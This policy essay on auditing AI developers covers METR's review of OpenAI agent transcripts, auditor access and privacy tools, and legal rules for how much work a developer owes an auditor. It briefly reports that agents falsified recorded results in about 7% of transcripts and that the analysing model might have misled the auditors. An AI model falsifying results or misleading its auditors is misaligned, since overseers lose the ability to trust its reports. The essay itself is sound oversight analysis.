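Less than two weeks after METR's proposal, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, a somewhat narrower set than METR had requested. This time METR could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in its collection. The episode suggests that a developer's first estimate of what is feasible may be negotiable. It also shows how an auditor without full access can check a sample by comparing it with a second set of records that should match it.

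METR published its report on August 26, four weeks after the agreement and the same day as OpenAI's. METR acknowledged several limits besides the missing times and uncaught errors. Many transcripts lacked some activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified a few of the recorded results. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had, but the investigators could not compare them with the originals. After leaving the building, they could no longer check some details against the data.

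Letting METR do the analysis still took a lot of OpenAI's time. Its staff collected data, explained how they had selected it, repeated METR's completeness test and reviewed several drafts. OpenAI also raised the limit on METR's use of its models tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that increase, six days would not have been nearly enough.

### Stolen weights and private conversations

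An auditor can read a model's activations or retrain it through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues concede that a skilled evaluator could still infer some details of the model's design from token probabilities. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting queries, recording what evaluators do and closing accounts on a fixed date. For the most sensitive work, they can use a secure room with screened visitors, an escort and no wireless connections on outside devices.

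These measures take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms to reduce it. They also argue that the benefits of more access may outweigh the downsides, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. That argument is weak because accepting those assessments shows only that companies value the access they chose to give, and deeper access may not be worth the downsides to them.

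Protecting users is a separate problem. Neither Charnock's taxonomy nor the RUSI matrix has a category for ordinary users' conversations, which an auditor would need for Request C. A secure room stops the auditor from taking these conversations away, but not from reading them.

One form of privacy-preserving computation uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can run a program on data without showing the data to whoever wrote the program. An auditor could send in a program that labels transcripts and get back only the totals, which would avoid most of the redaction that OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT logs required. If the enclave also hid the program from the developer, the developer would not learn which behavior the auditor was looking for.

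But somebody has to check that the program labels transcripts correctly. METR's AI agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A practical arrangement would let the auditor read a few hundred transcripts in a secure room, correct the program, and then run it on the rest inside an enclave.

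A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of proving a statement about data without revealing the data. For Request B, a developer could use one to prove that it had correctly counted the flags in a particular table, but not that the monitor had recorded every flag there. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools must become more efficient for large computations, and easier to operate, before developers can rely on them at scale.

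### Control and independence

When an auditor works on the developer's machines, the developer can see what the auditor does. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries. This guards against theft, but it also shows the developer what the auditor suspects. The European Commission can order a developer to turn this logging off. A better compromise might be for an independent party to hold the records and open them only if there are signs of a security breach.

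The developer also decides what the auditor's machines contain. An auditor needs a way to verify that the data and the model are the real ones, in addition to the guarantees that the news organizations lacked when they searched OpenAI's training data. METR used random tracing to verify data. For models, Brundage and colleagues propose using statistical signatures to compare the outputs of the audited model with those of the model customers use.

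METR also had to trust an OpenAI model, because it analyzed the transcripts mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. Auditors should be able to use a different company's model for at least part of the analysis, although the developer could reasonably require them to run it inside the developer's secure environment.

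Independence is harder to secure by technical means. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they said this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers cannot tell what a less dependent investigator would have written.

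Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, setting waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers and, at Assurance Level 3, having someone other than the developer pay. These measures are useful, but METR felt pressure even though it had taken no fee, because it needed OpenAI's permission to investigate at all. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. Illinois auditors will have this right, subject to the developer's security rules, but the developer will choose and pay them.

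## Comparing rules for where the duty should stop

An auditor with a legal right of access doesn't need the developer's permission, but lawmakers must still decide how much work the developer has to do to provide that access. A legislature, or a developer and an auditor drafting a contract, could choose among at least seven rules. The comparison here is original analysis, not a description of existing law, and it uses invented cost figures.

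- Existing documents: the developer hands over only what someone has already finished. This is the traditional FOIA rule.
- Stored fields: the developer must also run any query that its existing data fields can answer, as in the Ninth Circuit's gun-tracing decision.
- Normal means: the developer must produce whatever its own staff can produce with their usual software and skills. Ontario's test for public bodies is similar.
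- Fixed budget: the developer must do any kind of work the auditor asks for, up to a set number of hours or dollars. The British cost limit works this way, but only for information an authority already holds.
- Proportionality: someone weighs the cost and intrusion of each request against its value, as American judges do in lawsuits.
- Access: the developer lets the auditor do the work inside its systems.
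- Advance records: the law lists records that the developer must create and keep whether or not anyone asks for them, as the EU's AI Act does with the logs of high-risk systems.

### What the four requests might cost

Suppose staff time costs $150 an hour. For Request A, the finished evaluation report, an employee spends an hour finding the document, and two colleagues spend a total of three hours checking it for secrets. For Request B, the count of flagged agent sessions, an engineer needs two hours to write and test the query, and someone else spends an hour checking the result.

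Request C is for 2,000 de-identified transcripts labelled for a new behavior. Engineers spend 40 hours drawing the sample and setting up models to remove personal details and add the labels. Running the models costs $3 per transcript. People then check 400 of the transcripts, spending 15 minutes on each. Request D is to repeat a dangerous-capability test. Engineers spend 80 hours loading the old checkpoint, rebuilding the test and recording activations from one layer. Specialists spend 40 hours reviewing the results, and computing for the model's many long attempts costs $50,000.

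| Request | Engineer hours | Review hours | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | $0 | $600 |
| B | 2 | 1 | $20 | $470 |
| C | 40 | 100 | $6,000 | $27,000 |
| D | 80 | 40 | $50,000 | $68,000 |

All four together cost $96,070. That is about 0.02% of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer the Illinois audit rule covers, and roughly a sixth to a third of the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lightest audit.

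The next table applies the rules to the requests. It shows two versions of the fixed budget, one in hours and one in dollars, each applying to a single request.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing documents | Grants | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Stored fields | Grants | Grants | Grants the sample, refuses the labels | Refuses |
| Normal means | Grants | Grants | Unclear | Unclear |
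| Budget of 130 staff hours | Grants | Grants | Refuses | Grants |
| Budget of $30,000 | Grants | Grants | Grants | Refuses |
| Proportionality | Grants | Grants | Probably grants, perhaps with a smaller sample | Unclear |
| Access | Grants | Grants, but the auditor counts | Grants, but the auditor labels | Grants if access covers old checkpoints |
| Advance records | Grants if listed | Grants if listed | Refuses | Refuses |

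### Some odd results

The existing-documents rule grants Request A, for a report, and refuses Request B, for a total, even though B takes less work. Someone has to check the report for secrets before releasing it, while a total contains hardly any. A developer could still defend the rule as easy to apply, but not as a way to save much work.

Limits in staff hours and in dollars lead to opposite results for the expensive requests. Request C, for the transcripts, takes more staff time because people have to check the redactions and labels, but Request D, for the dangerous-capability test, uses far more computing. A limit in hours therefore allows D and rules out C, and a limit in dollars does the reverse. Dollars are the better unit for an AI developer, because if its agents did all the work on a request, the staff hours would fall almost to zero and a limit in hours would restrict nothing.

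A budget per request also gives the auditor a reason to split a large request into several small ones. A yearly budget avoids this and makes the auditor decide which requests matter most. In this example, $100,000 a year would pay for all four requests once.

The normal-means rule might cover more than its drafters expected. Existing rules of this kind cover only stored information, so they exclude Request D. But AI developers routinely run tests on checkpoints, and Ontario's wording covers records that staff can produce "from a machine readable record". An auditor could argue that a checkpoint is such a record and that a test result is produced from it. A court would probably reject that argument, but a legislature that borrowed the wording should say whether running a model counts as producing a record.

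Giving the auditor access costs too much for a small request. Suppose that building a secure workspace takes 150 engineer hours, or $22,500. That is nearly 50 times the cost of running the query for Request B. For all four requests, the developer might spend another 40 hours helping the auditor and the same $56,020 on computing, for a total of $84,520 including the workspace. The developer would save less than $12,000 in the first year, and the auditor would have more work. The developer would save more in later years because the workspace would already exist.

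A proportionality rule makes the sample size in Request C negotiable. If the behavior occurs in 1% of sessions, a random sample of 2,000 gives a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. A sample of 500 requires a quarter of the reading and gives a margin of about 0.9 points. The smaller sample could be enough for an auditor checking only whether the rate exceeds 3%, but an auditor comparing this year with last year might need the larger one.

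The advance-records rule cannot cover Request C, because nobody can list a label for a behavior they haven't thought of yet. It also cannot cover the result of a future test. But if the list includes transcripts, checkpoints and test settings, the auditor can obtain both the label and the test result under one of the other rules. If the list omits those records, the developer can delete them, and the auditor then cannot obtain the label or the result under any rule.

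### How each side could game the rules

A developer could store data in a form that makes queries useless. Suppose its monitors post each flag as a message in an engineering channel instead of writing it to a table, and six months of flags produce 5,000 messages. At two minutes per message, answering Request B would take about 167 hours and cost $25,000. Under the stored-fields rule, the developer would not have to answer the request. Under the $30,000 budget, it would have to read the messages, but this one count would use most of the budget.

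Placing the burden of proof on the developer catches a false claim that no query can produce the count, but does little when the claim is true. A better safeguard is to ignore any cost the developer could cheaply have avoided by storing the data sensibly. Published data inventories would help too, because an auditor who read that the flags existed only as messages could object before the audit year began. An officer of the company should have to swear that the inventory is complete, including datasets that research teams built for their own use.

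Developers can defeat every rule except the advance-records rule by deleting data early, so the law should set a minimum retention period. For a yearly audit, developers would have to keep a flag from the first day of the audit year for 12 months plus the time the auditor needs. A 15-month minimum would give the auditor three months. Keeping every conversation that long would reduce users' privacy, so the law could require developers to keep only the flags, the flagged sessions and a random sample of the other sessions.

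A developer could also flood the auditor with material. Asked for 2,000 transcripts, it could hand over a million and leave the auditor to find what it needs. At $3 per transcript, labelling alone would cost $3 million. The same tactic works under an access rule, since a developer can open hundreds of tables without explaining any of them. Cost-sharing addresses this well if the developer has to pay for sorting anything it supplied beyond the request. The developer should also have to supply the documentation its own engineers use.

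Auditors can misuse the rules as well. One with an academic interest in interpretability might request the features of every checkpoint for research and present the request as part of the audit. The existing-documents rule prevents this, but the budget and access rules do not. The auditor should have to connect each expensive request to a particular claim or legal duty under audit. Making the auditor share the cost would also discourage research requests, but this works poorly in Illinois, where the developer pays the auditor and might cover the auditor's share through a higher fee. A yearly budget is more reliable there.

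The auditor could avoid tipping off the developer by giving its reasons privately to a neutral technical referee. Brundage and colleagues recommend that independent mediators quickly resolve disputes about the scope or burden of a request. Mediators can only help the two sides agree, so a referee would also need the power to decide. An engineer in that role could settle many disputes about burden in an afternoon by looking at the database and trying the query. The news organizations suing OpenAI needed months of hearings to test similar claims.

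### When a developer refuses

When clients withhold evidence, financial auditors have long changed what they say in their report or refused to give an opinion. They do not need a court to do this.

The American standard is *AS 3105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. An auditor may give a clean opinion only after applying every procedure it considers necessary. If it could not, it may have to issue a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of a particular gap, or a disclaimer, stating that it has no opinion. When the client significantly restricts the audit, "ordinarily the auditor should disclaim an opinion".

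*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which the Irish regulator, IAASA, revised in May, requires an auditor who meets a serious restriction to first ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally has to tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If there is none, the auditor must decide how much an undetected error could matter. The auditor must give a qualified opinion if the possible errors could be material but not pervasive. If they could also be pervasive, for example because they might affect many parts of the accounts, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and lawful, or else disclaim an opinion.

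An auditor that issues a disclaimer must state in its report that it "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that it audited them. It also may not give a clean opinion on one part of the accounts in the same report. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that withheld all its agent logs could not advertise a clean opinion on its cybersecurity from the same audit.

Some of the American rules would transfer easily. Under the PCAOB's standard, a qualification must concern the possible effects on the accounts, not the restriction itself. If a developer promised to review every flagged session within two days and then refused Request B, its auditor should write that the developer kept its promises except for any flagged sessions that its staff may have left unreviewed. If the auditor instead wrote "except that we could not count the flags", readers would not learn what might be wrong.

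The American standard's passage on uncertainties in a company's accounts also treats missing evidence as a ground for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer if the evidence once existed but the client's retention policy made it unavailable. Under a similar rule, an AI auditor could qualify or disclaim its opinion without proving that a developer deleted its logs in bad faith.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite both standards as precedents. But under those standards, a missing document can lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, while an adverse opinion, which says the accounts are wrong, requires enough evidence that they are. This rule is a sensible default for AI audits because a developer may have a real security reason to refuse. An adverse inference would be fairer if a referee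 had rejected the developer's reasons and the developer still refused.

### Would qualified opinions work for AI?

The EU has tried something similar outside finance. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit of their compliance and entitles the auditors to all relevant data. The first 19 platforms published their reports in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them. By KPMG's count, auditors disclaimed an overall opinion in two reports.

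Many of the disclaimers had nothing to do with a refusal. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, arguing that the European Commission was investigating the company and might have contrary evidence. Yet EY wrote that Facebook "did not impose any limitations on our procedures and cooperated fully". EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design and operation of platforms' algorithmic systems, although under the act's preamble auditors should be competent to audit algorithms.

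Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, attributes the disclaimers about investigations partly to the auditors' fear of liability if the Commission later reached a different conclusion. Financial auditors use disclaimers against uncooperative clients, but these auditors had come to use them to avoid difficult questions. An AI audit law should therefore allow a disclaimer only when evidence is missing, and require the auditor to state whether the developer withheld it, never had it or deleted it.

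The audit of X shows another weakness. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on parts of X's risk management. Among other failings, X said it had separately assessed data-related risks but did not produce the assessment. FTI gave no conclusion on whether X had kept the documents behind its risk assessments, because it could not verify that the documents existed. This is roughly how an auditor should treat a company that cannot back up its claims. But X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations the Commission was investigating.

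Illinois developers will also choose their auditors, so the same thing could happen there. A useful safeguard would be to require a departing auditor to report any unresolved request to the attorney general, and its successor to start with that request.

A bad opinion may also carry little stigma. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 platforms received negative opinions in the second round and only one received a fully positive one. If nearly every company fails, customers cannot use the result to choose between them. A financial auditor's disclaimer matters in large part because investors and lenders usually expect clean accounts, but a developer can sell an AI model in Illinois without a clean audit.

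Governments could put some pressure on developers to answer auditors' queries. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits before public agencies buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defense. If agencies required an audit without a disclaimer, a developer that refused a query could lose a contract. Brundage and colleagues also propose certificates that lapse when the facts behind them change. A certificate could also lapse if the developer refused an important request.

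The legal basis in Illinois is uncertain. The Act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards arguably brings in the rules on qualified opinions. But the Act requires the auditor to describe whether the developer substantially complied, and does not mention giving no opinion. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column for accountants, complains that the Act describes a profession that does not exist.

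Financial auditors also have a better idea of what is material, because they can compare a possible error with the company's profits or assets. AI auditors have no agreed way to decide whether 50 unreviewed flags matter, and the answer depends on what the agents were doing. Until a standards body provides a method, an auditor who issues a qualified opinion should state the number of unreviewed flags and the worst plausible consequence, so that readers can judge.

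### The case for a narrow duty

The industry's first argument is that a developer's internal teams know their systems well. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. It considers outside work especially valuable when a model is near a dangerous capability threshold or the developer is using a new kind of safeguard. On this view, a general duty to produce whatever an auditor asks for would take effort away from the cases that need it most. In the invented example, Requests C and D take 260 staff hours, and much of that time would come from people who otherwise test and monitor models.

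New work may also fail to yield reliable answers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is sympathetic to outside assessment, says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want. A developer forced to repeat a test might produce a second unreliable number and then have to explain why it differs from the first. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, relays a commenter's view that AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. Finished records suit such questions better than open-ended analysis does.

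Deeper access also increases the security risks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that an auditor who works for several developers may carry one company's secrets to another.

The best argument for a narrow duty is that people can apply it quickly. A developer that must hand over finished documents has little room to object, so an auditor might have them within days. Under a vague duty to do whatever is reasonable, the parties might spend the audit year arguing about Request D while Request A went unanswered.

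### The case for a broad duty

A narrow duty lets the developer decide what the auditor can find out, because the developer decides which reports to write. For example, a company that never counts its flags has no count to hand over. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow audits let organizations meet their commitments "in form but not in substance". They want auditors to choose their own methods and to be able to widen an inquiry, since important problems may emerge only after the work has started.

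*Assessing AI* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), similarly calls for impartial scrutiny "without constraint on the scope of inquiry". It argues that such scrutiny is necessary to reveal risks and to put enough outside pressure on companies to take them seriously. This argument supports auditors' freedom to ask any question much more strongly than it supports a right to make the developer do the work of answering.

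*Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data that algorithm audits need, found that privacy measures such as removing detail or substituting synthetic data can mislead auditors and hide disparities between demographic groups. An auditor who accepts a heavily processed sample may therefore be confident in a wrong conclusion. For Request C, this is a reason to let auditors read detailed data in a secure setting instead of making the developer prepare a sanitized copy.

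The European audits suggest that self-reported figures are hard to check even when auditors have a broad legal right to the data. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, reviewed the reports on all 19 platforms and found significant challenges in verifying the platforms' transparency practices. But Holznagel saw no sign that the auditors had carried out broad empirical tests, and a broad duty achieves little if auditors do not use the access it gives them.

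*Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, gives a wider reason for collecting more evidence. Policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law that produces evidence about AI risks makes that choice easier, but a narrow audit duty would produce only evidence that developers had already decided to create.

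### Answers to the four requests

The arguments for a broad duty are stronger than those for a narrow one when the data is already stored, but weaker when the request requires new work. A developer should not be able to withhold a fact in its database because nobody has run the query. It can, however, fairly object to doing open-ended research that the auditor could do. A good law would therefore combine the stored-fields rule with auditor access for further analysis, a yearly budget in dollars, and a list of records that developers must keep. These are judgments about what the law should require, not predictions of what courts will decide.

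The developer should hand over the report in Request A without redactions that would prevent the auditor from checking it. If the developer fears a leak, it can require the auditor to read the report on the developer's premises.

For Request B, the developer should run the query, show the auditor the code and let the auditor repeat it. The developer can add a note about false alarms. If it stored the flags so badly that no query works, it should bear the cost of reading the messages, and that cost should not count against the auditor's budget.

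The developer and the auditor should split the work in Request C. The developer draws the sample as the auditor specifies, replaces account numbers with consistent codes and provides a secure place to read the transcripts. The auditor does the labelling and may use a model on the developer's machines, with the computing counted against the yearly budget. Because the transcripts stay with the developer, it can leave in the details that show what the agent did.

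For Request D, the auditor should start with the original transcripts and settings. If those leave real doubt about a specific claim, the developer should load the checkpoint and let the auditor run a small part of the test. Running a tenth of the attempts would cost about $5,000 in computing in this example, and the referee could approve the rest if the early results justified it. Recording activations from one named layer adds little to that cost once the model is running, and the recordings can stay on the developer's machines. If the developer has deleted the checkpoint, the auditor should report that it could not verify the claim and explain why.
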